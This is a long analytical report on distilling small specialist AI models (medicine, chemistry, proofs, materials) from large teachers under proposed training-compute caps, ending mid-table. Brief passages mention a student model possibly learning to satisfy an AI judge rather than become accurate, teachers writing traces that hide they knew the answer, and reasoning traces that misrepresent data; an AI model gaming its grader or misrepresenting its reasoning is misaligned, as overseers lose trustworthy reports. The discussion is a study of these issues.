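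Resonance-27B could beat its teacher, Kimi K3, partly because Kimi K3 had the answers when it wrote the training examples. The patent data often omits the chemical that drives a reaction. On the test, Kimi K3 tended to conclude in such cases that nothing would happen. When it knew the product, it could explain what must have happened, and Resonance-27B learned from those explanations to fill in the missing step. This skill combines chemistry with familiarity with how the dataset records reactions. Claude Opus 5 had no such practice, so its near tie with Resonance-27B probably makes Resonance-27B look better at chemistry than it is.

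### Mathematical proofs

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) used Lean to train two provers, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Their main teacher was DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671 billion parameters. The students first trained on the teacher's proofs and its corrections of failed proofs, then on their own proofs that Lean had verified.

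The team generated new problems during training to keep them at a useful difficulty. When a student failed to prove a theorem, a program extracted the unfinished steps and turned them into easier theorems. A general model also wrote simpler versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. Some of the new statements might be false, so the team added their negations, and the student learned to prove whichever was true.

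With 32 attempts per problem, the smaller student proved 84.6% of the theorems in MiniF2F, a set of mostly high-school competition problems, and its teacher proved 82.4%. The difference was larger on PutnamBench, a set of 644 university competition problems, where the 32-billion-parameter student solved 86 with 184 attempts per problem and the teacher solved 47 with 1,024.

Small provers have improved only gradually since then. *Compile to Compress* (2026) raised a version of the larger Goedel model to 110 of 660 PutnamBench problems, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 93 of 672 for its own model. *Pythagoras-Prover* also lists 331 for Seed-Prover, which uses far more computation on each problem. General models have become strong provers without special training. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) gave general models a program that plans a proof, checks it and revises the plan when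 the proof fails. The system proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. PutnamBench covers earlier years, so the scores are not directly comparable, but small specialists seem to have led general models only briefly.

QED-Nano writes proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (*QED-Nano*, 2026) started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as MedPsy. They trained it on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model, and then used reinforcement learning with another language model grading its proofs. Both tests below consist of olympiad-style problems.

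| Average grade (%) | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| After imitating the teacher | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| Finished student | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| Finished student, combining many attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| Teacher | 57.9 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 |

On its own, the student closed 52% of the gap on IMO-ProofBench and 62% on ProofBench. It matched its teacher when it could write several attempts, summarise them and try again, which took about two million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt. MIRI's cap limits training but not how much a finished model writes, so a small specialist under the cap could make up for some of its size this way. However, the teacher was scored without this procedure and would probably score higher with it.

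### Materials and cells

The materials specialist built by Chen, Huang and colleagues comes closest to frontier models on questions from current research. Their benchmark has 330 multiple-choice problems, each based on a real study. A typical problem describes a material, how researchers tested it, and some of the measurements. The model must identify a measurement that the team has withheld. Some of the results came from partner laboratories that had not yet published them.

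The team started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. They trained it on about 11 billion tokens, mostly from papers on materials. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, then wrote questions from the papers and answered them without looking at the papers, and the smaller model trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. In a final stage, the smaller model learned to answer without evidence the way it had answered with it.

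The specialist's score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, while GPT-6 Astra, the best general model tested, scored 53.7%. With so few problems, the difference between the two models is well within the margin of error. The score may also overstate the specialist's ability. Its training text left out papers from 2026 onwards, but many of the problems come from older studies, some of which it may have trained on. Most problems also have several correct options, and choosing even one wrong option earns zero. The specialist added wrong options to a complete set of right ones on 5% of these problems, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of its gain could therefore reflect caution about selecting options, which it may have learned from its training questions.

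In biology, *SynthPert* (2025) describes a student model that predicts how a cell's genes respond when researchers disturb one of them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote explanations, and the student trained on about 14,000 that passed a quality check. The student scored 89%, compared with 52% for o4-mini. On a cell type absent from the training data, the student scored 87%, while a model trained on the experimental results without explanations scored 40%.

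Accuracy can overstate a model's ability here, because a model that usually predicts "no change" will score well if most genes don't respond. The student scored a less impressive 78% on AUROC, which does not depend on how common each answer is. A model can also reach a correct prediction through unsound reasoning. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) reports that the reasoning traces of two other biology models, BioReason and BioReason-Pro, can misrepresent the data they describe.

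### What allows a student to pass its teacher

The students that most clearly outperformed their teachers learned from information that the teachers lacked when tested. The Goedel models used Lean to check which proofs were valid, and Kimi K3 was given the product of each reaction from patent records before it wrote its explanation. SynthPert's student apparently benefited from training only on the better explanations. QED-Nano had only another language model's grades to learn from, and it had to write far more to catch up with its teacher.

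The need for a checker limits where the method will work. A proof or a molecular formula is quick to check, but testing a new drug or alloy takes months of laboratory work. A teacher's ability matters most where checking is slow, which is also where there is the least evidence that students can match their teachers.

### Which of these models would fit under a low cap

Most of these specialists have backbones above MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, by the same formula used for the medical models.

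| Specialist | Backbone | Backbone's training compute | Compared with its teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| QED-Nano | Qwen3-4B | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | Level, with many attempts |
| Resonance-8B | Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Behind |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Slightly ahead on MiniF2F |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Qwen3-32B | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | Well ahead on PutnamBench |

The backbones of ether0 and Resonance-27B are probably above the cap as well. A model with 24 to 27 billion parameters reaches 10^24 FLOP after training on six or seven trillion tokens, about a fifth of the text that Alibaba used for Qwen3. Existing backbones would stay legal under MIRI's draft, but a developer starting from scratch could train only the smallest of them.

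The draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is easier to meet, though reinforcement learning can come close to it. The materials specialist's training on papers took only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. The last stage of ether0's training used 384 H100 chips for four days, which is at most 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and probably less. The seven earlier runs would also count toward the limit.

### Research calculations by general models

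*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer. One problem is to calculate a quantity called the Page time for a string-shaped black hole in four dimensions, when the published calculation covers five. A model has to find the paper, adapt the equations, write a program to solve them and avoid several numerical pitfalls.

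GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for under $3 each on average. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

| Agent | Problems solved (of 50) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 |

None of the five models is a distilled specialist, and there is no sign that anyone has tried one on these problems. ether0 would be poorly suited to this kind of work even in its own field, because it wasn't trained to use tools. DeepSeek's result shows that scores on easier tests may not predict performance on research problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.2% on *Physics*, where the answers are known, only about two points below GPT-6 Astra, but it solved little more than half as many of the research calculations as GPT-6 Astra did.

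General models have gone further still in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues list important open problems that AI agents solved in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem (one of the seven Millennium Prize problems) and the "dying percolation" conjecture. No distilled specialist has a comparable result.

### Does distillation pass on only solved problems?

Sceptics can object that a student learns the solutions to old problems rather than how to solve new ones. Much of the training material consists of such solutions. In the method behind *MatVerse* (2026), a materials science model, the teacher receives the correct answer and must write as if it were solving the problem from scratch, without mentioning that it knew the answer. Kimi K3 also had the answers. Such traces tend to go directly to the known result, so they give students few examples of recovering from a mistake.

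The larger Goedel model solved more PutnamBench problems than its teacher did, so it cannot simply have memorised the teacher's solutions. However, people had solved those problems long before, so they were new only to the model.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing discovery. They trained two open-weight models on materials from a November 2024 copy of a public database, first on 10,000 examples without reasoning and then on 4,000 with reasoning traces from Claude Opus 5. The models then had to propose the exact formulas of materials added to the database by September 2025, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. For each material, the models received the elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure that did not reveal the formula.

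Both models recovered some of these materials, and did so more often after the second stage, though that stage added examples as well as reasoning. One of the two was Gemma 3 12B, which falls narrowly below MIRI's cap. The researchers also varied how many training examples were one of a kind:

Monofact rate = combinations of elements that appear exactly once / number of training examples

The models found more new materials when more of the training examples appeared only once, even when the total number of combinations stayed the same. The theory is that the share of things seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. A model trained on a sample with many of these learns to put more probability on things it has not seen, and any discovery has to be one of those things.

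A model's plausible new candidates include false proposals as well as real discoveries. If each candidate has a probability g of being real, the model should produce g / (1 − g) real ones for every false one. At g = 0.2, that is one real candidate for every four false ones, so somebody still has to test them. The experiment also helped the models considerably by giving them a description of the crystal structure, which a scientist looking for a new material would not usually have.

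At least one small distilled model has improved on the best known answer to an open problem. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter general model that DeepSeek had distilled from a larger one. The model repeatedly proposed solutions, a program scored them, and the model tried to improve on the best. On a circle-packing problem, it beat AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on much larger models. This was one of four open problems in the study, and a program could score every attempt at all four.

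These cases don't rule out a narrower version of the objection. When Resonance-8B trained on its own attempts, its accuracy on a single try rose by about 13 points, but the share of reactions it could solve at least once in nine tries rose by only about 4. The training mostly made it more reliable at finding answers it could already find. Qu and colleagues likewise say that QED-Nano relies on heavy computation where a mathematician would look for an elegant idea, and they consider producing new ideas an unsolved problem for language models in general.

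The teachers may also be unable to choose good problems to work on. Chandra and colleagues find that current agents, when asked to suggest new physics problems, dwell on details a physicist would find uninteresting, and that they are poor at switching to a more tractable question when the original is too hard. A student distilled from these agents would be unlikely to learn either skill.

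## What the student fails to learn from the teacher

Most of the scores reported so far are for final answers, but doctors also read the reasoning behind an answer. A student model can get better at choosing answers while its reasoning gets worse, as *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found in a small medical model after distillation.

### An audit of reasoning steps

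The team used a common distillation method, training Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate the working that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote out for MedQA's training questions. They then tested the student on all 1,273 MedQA test questions. With one attempt per question, its accuracy rose from 72.9% before distillation to 76.3% after. With 64 attempts per question, counting only the most common answer, it rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely after distillation.

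To check the working, the researchers took one attempt per question from each model and split it into steps, usually numbered points or paragraphs. They gave each step separately to a judge, the language model Kimi K2.6, along with the question and the correct answer. They told the judge to ignore tone and mark the step as correct, wrong or uncertain.

Step error rate = wrong steps / (wrong steps + correct steps)

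| | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 7,081 | 3,117 | 30.6% |
| Student after distillation | 4,058 | 4,113 | 50.3% |
| Teacher | 5,700 | 1,194 | 17.3% |

The student wrote fewer steps after distillation, but more of them were wrong. Per question, wrong steps rose from about 2.4 to 3.2 and correct steps fell from about 5.6 to 3.2.

To check whether the judge was only penalizing the distilled student's smoother prose, the researchers had a model rewrite the original student's steps as prose and the distilled student's steps as a numbered outline. The difference remained, as it did when they hid the correct answer from the judge (28.8% before distillation, 46.2% after). The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction, because two weaker judge models found increases of only about 8 points and gave no verdict on more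 than half of the steps.

A clinical expert also marked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. Adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, the error rates were 27.4% for the original student, 40.7% for the distilled student and 2.4% for the teacher. The teacher is clearly better than either version of the student. But 150 steps across three models are too few to establish the 13-point difference between the two versions, so this mainly adds some support to the judge's result.

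The researchers repeated the experiment with other students on the first 500 questions, using one attempt per question.

| Student | Accuracy before and after (%) | Step error rate before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6, 76.6 | 31.0, 50.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6, 80.8 | 31.5, 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8, 84.2 | 22.8, 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8, 73.6 | 31.2, 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6, 67.6 | 56.5, 49.1 |

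The smallest Qwen3 student got worse by 19 points, and the two larger ones by 6 to 8. The exception was Mistral-7B, which was so weak at the start that training on the teacher's worked solutions improved both its answers and its reasoning.

When the 8-billion-parameter student learned from Qwen3-14B, a weaker teacher than DeepSeek, its step error rate rose to 41.1%, an increase about half as large as under DeepSeek. Its majority-vote accuracy rose by 4.1 points, less than half the gain under DeepSeek.

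Jiang and colleagues think the problem arises when a short answer gives little evidence of whether a long explanation is true. A multiple-choice answer from A to D can confirm the diagnosis, but not the claims about symptoms, drugs and rival diseases that led to it. The student learns where a doctor would name a mechanism or rule something out, but doesn't always learn the right fact to put there. On school science questions, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, they found no clear increase in errors.

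Rejection sampling keeps any trace that ends in the right answer, even if some of its steps are wrong. On questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, its step error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A developer who trained another model on the distilled student's traces with correct answers would pass on many false claims.

Readers would have little warning of the student's errors, because it used words such as "may" and "likely" about as often after distillation as before. In the RaDaR trial, doctors with the model's help were more often confident in wrong diagnoses. Persuasive but false reasoning is one possible cause, though the trial did not test this.

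The audit has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The error rates depend on the judge, and the researchers call for larger audits by several experts. They measured whether each step was factually correct, but not whether the explanation was complete or whether the model relied on it. They have not found the full cause of the problem or a remedy. The student trained only on MedQA questions, whereas MedPsy, OctoMed and RaDaR trained on much more varied material, and nobody appears to have audited those models in the same way.

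### Why accuracy rose anyway

Most of the questions that distillation corrected were ones where the right answer had already been the student's second choice. Distillation changed the majority vote from wrong to right on 159 questions, and on 123 of these the right answer had been the second most common in the original student's 64 attempts. It changed the vote from right to wrong on 40 other questions.

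Suppose 30 of the student's 64 attempts attribute a patient's cough to acid reflux and 25 attribute it to lisinopril, the correct answer. If distillation moves six attempts from reflux to lisinopril, lisinopril wins the vote, though the student may have learned nothing more about how lisinopril causes a cough. Small shifts like this can change the voted answer from wrong to right, which helps explain why accuracy rose much more by majority vote than on single attempts.

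Distillation helped much less on questions that the original student never answered correctly in 64 attempts. There were 48 such questions, and voting over the distilled student's answers gave the right answer on only seven. In this experiment the student mostly became better at choosing among answers it could already produce.

The distilled student's reasoning still seems to influence its choice of answer, rather than only justify it afterwards, even though the reasoning contains many false statements. Before writing any reasoning, the distilled student gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original student, and it settled on an answer later in its reasoning than the original did.

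### Imitating style without substance

In 2023 many developers were training small models on ChatGPT's output, and some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of training text. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitators' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

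On Natural Questions, however, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20% to 15% after it trained on general ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitation models had learned to write lists where ChatGPT did and to sound authoritative, and crowd workers often missed their errors.

Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions, the same model scored 27%, closing 64% of the gap. Distilling a medical specialist is a form of narrow imitation, so the study is less discouraging for specialists than its title suggests.

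Gudibande and colleagues accept the view that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. If the teacher's text contains facts outside the student's knowledge, the student may learn to guess. The false steps in the medical audit fit this explanation.

Imitation has become more effective since 2023. Base models are much stronger, and teachers now supply full reasoning traces, which developers can check against an answer key. Developers also train on far more text. If MedPsy's 10.2 million examples averaged 900 tokens, they contained about 60 times as much text as the largest imitation set in the 2023 study. The large gains that MedPsy and OctoMed made on exams are hard to explain by style alone.

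Students may still pick up style sooner than knowledge. In MedPsy's comparison of teachers, the choice of teacher affected HealthBench scores far more than exam scores. But HealthBench rewards content as well as style, so this is only weak evidence.

### How many facts a small model can store

A student can learn only as many facts as its weights can store. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured this capacity by training models on invented biographies containing a known amount of information. With enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about two bits per parameter.

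At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by one estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. A 4-billion-parameter student could hold about 8 billion bits. The essential facts of medicine should fit, as long as the model's other knowledge doesn't take up too much of the space.

Getting the facts into the model is harder. The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact in training to store two bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored only about one. Mixing the useful text with seven times as much junk reduced capacity much further, although labelling the useful text recovered most of the loss. Facts about rare diseases appear in few documents, so a student may never learn them even if it has room. Synthetic cases can supply the missing repetition, which may be why RaDaR kept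 improving as its developers added cases for each disease.

Compressing a model to run on a phone can also make it lose knowledge. Storing each weight in eight bits did no harm in these tests, but storing it in four bits reduced the model's capacity for knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Better training methods alone probably won't give a small student a large teacher's memory for obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models on 1,400 questions about facts that a model cannot work out, such as the year an institution was founded. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Among models of the same size, newer ones did no better than older ones, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. These results may not fully apply to medical specialists, because the questions were mostly not medical and a specialist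 can give up general knowledge to make room for its own field.

A compute cap does not directly limit how many facts a model can hold. Training compute depends on the number of parameters a model uses for each token, but Li found that recall in mixture-of-experts models depends more on the total number. A developer who needed a knowledgeable model under the cap might therefore do better with a mixture of experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, than with an ordinary model of 4 billion parameters.

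### Teachers that are too strong

A small student can struggle to learn from a very capable teacher, a problem called the capacity gap. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared short solutions with long ones that included doubts and corrections, and solutions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 72-billion-parameter teacher. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests.

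| Student | Short solutions | Long solutions | Smaller teacher | Larger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, and the two smallest learned more from the smaller teacher. Larger students did better with long solutions and the larger teacher. Mixing short and long solutions also helped small students, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.9 with one long solution for every four short ones. A small model that already specialised in mathematics had less trouble with difficult solutions. This lends some support to teaching a medical student model broad knowledge first, as MedPsy's developers did.

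A later study cast doubt on how much the capacity gap matters in practice. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran these experiments and also tested the students before distillation. In most cases distillation had made the students worse, whichever teacher they had, so the original comparison had mostly shown which teacher did less harm.

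The original experiment also kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the strong teacher's main advantages. Kajitsuka and colleagues let each teacher contribute all its correct solutions and chose reasoning tasks where the students had more to learn. Signs of a capacity gap appeared in 8 of 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size, but in only 2 of 10 when they differed in the length of their reasoning. When one teacher was much better at the task, its students did at least as well as the other's. The stronger teachers helped mainly by supplying more correct examples. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets.

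Developers can also adapt the teacher to the student by training the teacher further before distillation, as *TeacherGRPO* (2026) proposes. The evidence so far covers only small models on general reasoning tests. For specialists with several billion parameters, the capacity gap justifies comparing teachers and testing the backbone before training it, but it is a weak reason to avoid strong teachers.

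### Distillation scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fits one to experiments at Apple with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned general language from scratch by matching the teacher's probabilities on ordinary web text.

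The law predicts the student's average next-token loss on new text, where lower is better:

Lₛ = Lₜ + G × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

G = Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁)

Here Lₛ is the student's loss and Lₜ is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would reach by training on D tokens of ordinary text without a teacher. The other symbols are positive constants that the researchers estimated from the experiments.

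The term in brackets in the first line measures how far the student falls short of copying its teacher, and it shrinks as the student grows or trains on more text. The factor G gives that shortfall more weight as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers Lₜ but raises G. At first the student benefits overall, but once the teacher is far enough ahead of what the student could learn without it, further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse. This is the capacity gap again, and the law implies that larger students can make use of better teachers.

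According to the law, a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A smaller teacher with the same loss would produce an equally good student and cost less to run.

The law also predicts when distillation is worthwhile. With a limited amount of text or compute, a student learns more from a suitable teacher than from ordinary training. With enough of either, ordinary training catches up, though larger students need more before it does. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, it would do better to spend all the compute on the student.

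Under MIRI's draft, teachers above the cap have already been trained, which is the more favourable case for distillation. Under Miotti's treaty, a developer would need to train a new teacher below the cap, which would make sense only if the teacher had several students or some other use.

The formula fits the experiments to within about 1%, but it may not hold for medical specialists, which usually start from a trained backbone. Applying the formula at 10^24 FLOP also means extrapolating well beyond the experiments, since even the largest model trained on the most text would have used only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

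### Is the teacher a ceiling?

Intuitively, a student can't surpass the model it copies. Gudibande and colleagues wrote that imitators are "roughly upper-bounded" by their target. The scaling law implies the same limit because it predicts the student's loss by adding only positive terms to the teacher's loss, Lₜ.

In some of the experiments behind the scaling law, students reached a lower loss than their teachers, which the law's formula fails to capture. These students had learned only from their teachers' probabilities. One possible explanation is that a capable student smooths out some of its teacher's mistakes.

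The specialists that clearly beat their teachers also had outside help, such as known diagnoses or a proof checker. A narrower and more plausible version of the claim is that a student will rarely do much better than its teacher without an answer key, experiment or checker.

Most students discussed here are well below any such ceiling. On MedBullets5, a set of difficult clinical cases, the student in the medical audit improved from 53.4% to 57.4%, closing only 17% of the accuracy gap with its teacher, which scored 76.5%. The student's step error rate rose from 65.5% to 78.4%, compared with 44.3% for the teacher. A better teacher might not have helped, since this student had learned so little of what its teacher could already do.

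### Can developers repair these failures?

Defenders of specialists have a good case that a student doesn't need to remember every fact if it can look facts up. Li cites earlier work in which models failed to recall obscure facts but answered correctly when they could retrieve them, and Zhong's results on rare diseases point the same way. But a model has to know what to look up, and it can misread what it finds. None of the studies described here measured whether retrieval lowers the step error rate.

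Another reply is that developers can use larger students. In the audit, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students got worse by much less than the smallest one, but the improvement did not continue from 14 billion to 32 billion. A low cap also limits this option. Training Qwen3-14B took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit in MIRI's draft, so a hospital could use it under that draft only because it already exists.

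Developers can also try to correct the teaching material. *MedCoach* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used a second large model to break the teacher's reasoning into smaller questions and check each part against a database of drugs, genes and diseases. For a question about drug overdoses, one smaller question might be whether norepinephrine is the right treatment for too much sotalol, a heart drug. The student first learned to answer the smaller questions, then to prefer true explanations to versions with a deliberate error, such as the wrong drug or a reversed relationship. Finally, it trained on the complete reasoning.

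This method raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average on five medical tests from 59.5% to 65.0%, compared with 62.5% after standard distillation. The teacher scored 81.6%, so the method closed about 25% of the gap, while standard distillation closed about 13%. The method targets the kind of false statement that the audit found, but MedCoach measured only the accuracy of final answers, which improved in the audit even as the reasoning got worse.

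In *MedThink* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the teacher found the student's mistakes and wrote a corrective explanation for each. The detailed results do not support the paper's claim that this method beat all the alternatives tested. On CMExam, a Chinese medical exam, the MedThink student scored 27%, while a student trained by one of the other methods scored 49%. On 200 new questions about digestive diseases, the MedThink student answered 116 correctly, and the best alternative answered 122. The overall figure of 56.4% for digestive diseases includes 755 questions that the student had trained on. MedThink did raise accuracy on patient consultations from 79% to 89%, whereas ordinary distillation lowered it to 68%. Su and colleagues did not audit individual steps either.

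Reinforcement learning could repair reasoning if the reward depended on whether each step was true. MedPsy's reward did not check the steps, so an answer with a false step could still earn the full reward. Lean can check each step of a mathematical proof, but medicine has no equivalent program. A language model could check the steps instead, but two of the judges in the audit agreed only moderately on which steps were wrong. A student might also learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more accurate.

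On-policy distillation is another possibility, because the teacher would respond to the student's own false statements instead of only providing good examples to copy. Nobody seems to have tested whether it makes the individual steps of medical reasoning more accurate. For now, Jiang and colleagues recommend that developers who show users a distilled medical model's reasoning also publish a small audit of its steps.

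## In what sense specialists depend on above-cap teachers

MedPsy can answer questions on a phone that has no connection to any other model, so a finished specialist does not need its teacher to work. Developers may still need the teacher, for example to rebuild the specialist, teach it something new or make a better one. The argument's third premise is that they can maintain a specialist without an above-cap teacher that continues to exist, be updated and be available for use. The claim that specialists "depend on" large models can mean at least four things, and only some of them count against this premise.

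### Four kinds of dependence

- Historical dependence: the specialist would not exist, or would be worse, if nobody had ever built the teacher.
- Stock dependence: developers need a saved collection of the teacher's output, for example to repeat the training on a newer backbone.
- Running dependence: developers need a teacher that still answers, because they have new questions for it or want to use on-policy distillation.
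- Renewal dependence: developers need better teachers to come, because the present one has little left to teach.

A developer can need a teacher's answers without needing continued access to the teacher. Tether trained MedPsy on answers that Baichuan-M3 had already written, so it could have done without the model once it had saved them. Alibaba used on-policy distillation for its small Qwen3 models, so it had to keep a large teacher running until their training ended.

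We can separate the four kinds by comparing four scenarios that differ only in what happens to one teacher. In the first, nobody ever builds it. In the second, its owner deletes it once it has taught its students. In the third, it runs unchanged. In the fourth, its developer keeps improving it.

| The teacher | Its students still work | Developers can retrain on its saved answers | It answers new questions | Its answers get better |
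|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never built | There are none | No | No | No |
| Deleted after teaching | Yes | If they kept the text | No | No |
| Runs unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps improving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The size of each dependence is the difference in Q between two of these worlds. Q is the score, on an agreed test and date, of the best specialist that developers could have.

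Historical = Q(deleted, text lost) − Q(never built)

Stock = Q(deleted, text kept) − Q(deleted, text lost)

Running = Q(unchanged) − Q(deleted, text kept)

Renewal = Q(improving) − Q(unchanged)

The last three kinds of dependence are close to zero when developers finish a specialist, because the developers already have the best model they know how to get from that teacher. These three grow later, as better backbones appear and medicine changes. Historical dependence exists from the start, and Tether's experiments give a rough idea of its size for MedPsy. When Vitabile and colleagues skipped imitation and used only reinforcement learning, exam scores peaked about six points lower. A teacher's text therefore added roughly that much on those tests for a developer who already had the backbone and an answer key. A different teacher might have supplied much of that gain.

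A cap cannot produce the never-built world for a teacher that already exists. MIRI's draft would leave today's teachers running unchanged, and Miotti's treaty would require their deletion. The never-built world applies only to teachers that a cap prevents, such as the model that would have taught RaDaR's successor in 2030. A critic could correctly say that today's distilled specialists would not exist without large models. This does not contradict the third premise, which concerns what developers need from now on, but it does count against the claim that a cap adopted in 2020 would have left medicine with the same specialists.

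### The models behind MedPsy

Baichuan-M3 was only the last in a long line of models that contributed to MedPsy. The technical reports document most of the links.

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not name the base model. The model card, Baichuan AI's *Baichuan-M3-235B*, lists it as Qwen3 without giving a size, and only one Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters. MedPsy's teacher and backbone therefore almost certainly come from the same family.

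OpenAI's GPT-5 helped train Baichuan-M3 indirectly, though Dou and colleagues do not mention a larger model writing its medical answers. To reward accuracy, the team split each reply into single factual claims and had a search program check every claim against medical sources. GPT-5 split replies well but was too slow to use during reinforcement learning, so the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its output. After this training, the smaller model found 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found, up from 30%. Training with these checks cut the share of Baichuan-M3's claims that the sources contradicted from 4.7% to 2.5%.

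MedPsy's backbone is a small Qwen3 model. Alibaba distilled the small Qwen3 models from Qwen3-32B and the 235-billion-parameter flagship, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The report does not cover the later release of Qwen3-4B that MedPsy-4B starts from, so only the original Qwen3-4B is certain to have been distilled this way.

The two large Qwen3 models themselves learned from older models. Before their reinforcement learning, Alibaba trained them on reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, one of its earlier reasoning models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had already filtered out problems that it could solve without step-by-step reasoning or whose answers would be hard to verify. When QwQ-32B kept failing to solve a problem, people judged its answers.

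Further back, Qwen2.5 models helped produce the text for Qwen3's first training run. One version extracted text from PDF pages and another cleaned it up. General, mathematical and programming versions generated textbooks, questions with answers, and code. The extraction and the generation each produced trillions of tokens.

The last contributor is Fleming-R1-32B, which wrote some of MedPsy's training questions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fleming-R1*, built it from Qwen3-32B.

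| Model | What it supplied | Who used it | Above 10^24 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 family | Training text, and the choice of reasoning problems | All Qwen3 models; the large ones | The 72B version is |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning traces | Large Qwen3 models | Yes, if built on Qwen2.5-32B |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B | Answers and probabilities | Small Qwen3 models | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Starting weights | Baichuan-M3 | Yes |
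| GPT-5 | Examples of splitting replies into claims | Baichuan-M3's fact checker | Almost certainly |
| Fleming-R1-32B | Questions | MedPsy | Yes |
| Baichuan-M3 | Worked answers | MedPsy | Yes |

MedPsy depends on above-cap models in every part of its lineage under MIRI's cap, but hardly at all under a cap of 10^25. The usual formula puts every Qwen model in the table below 10^25, so the only above-cap contributions are GPT-5's help with the fact checker and perhaps that of a GPT-4-class model, which checked Fleming-R1's training data.

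### How much of the dependence is in the backbone

MedPsy's backbone seems to have mattered at least as much as its medical teacher. Vitabile and colleagues applied the same four stages of medical training to two backbones of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into a Qwen2.5 model.

| Closed-ended average | Before medical training | After |
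|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B model | 28.4 | 52.2 |
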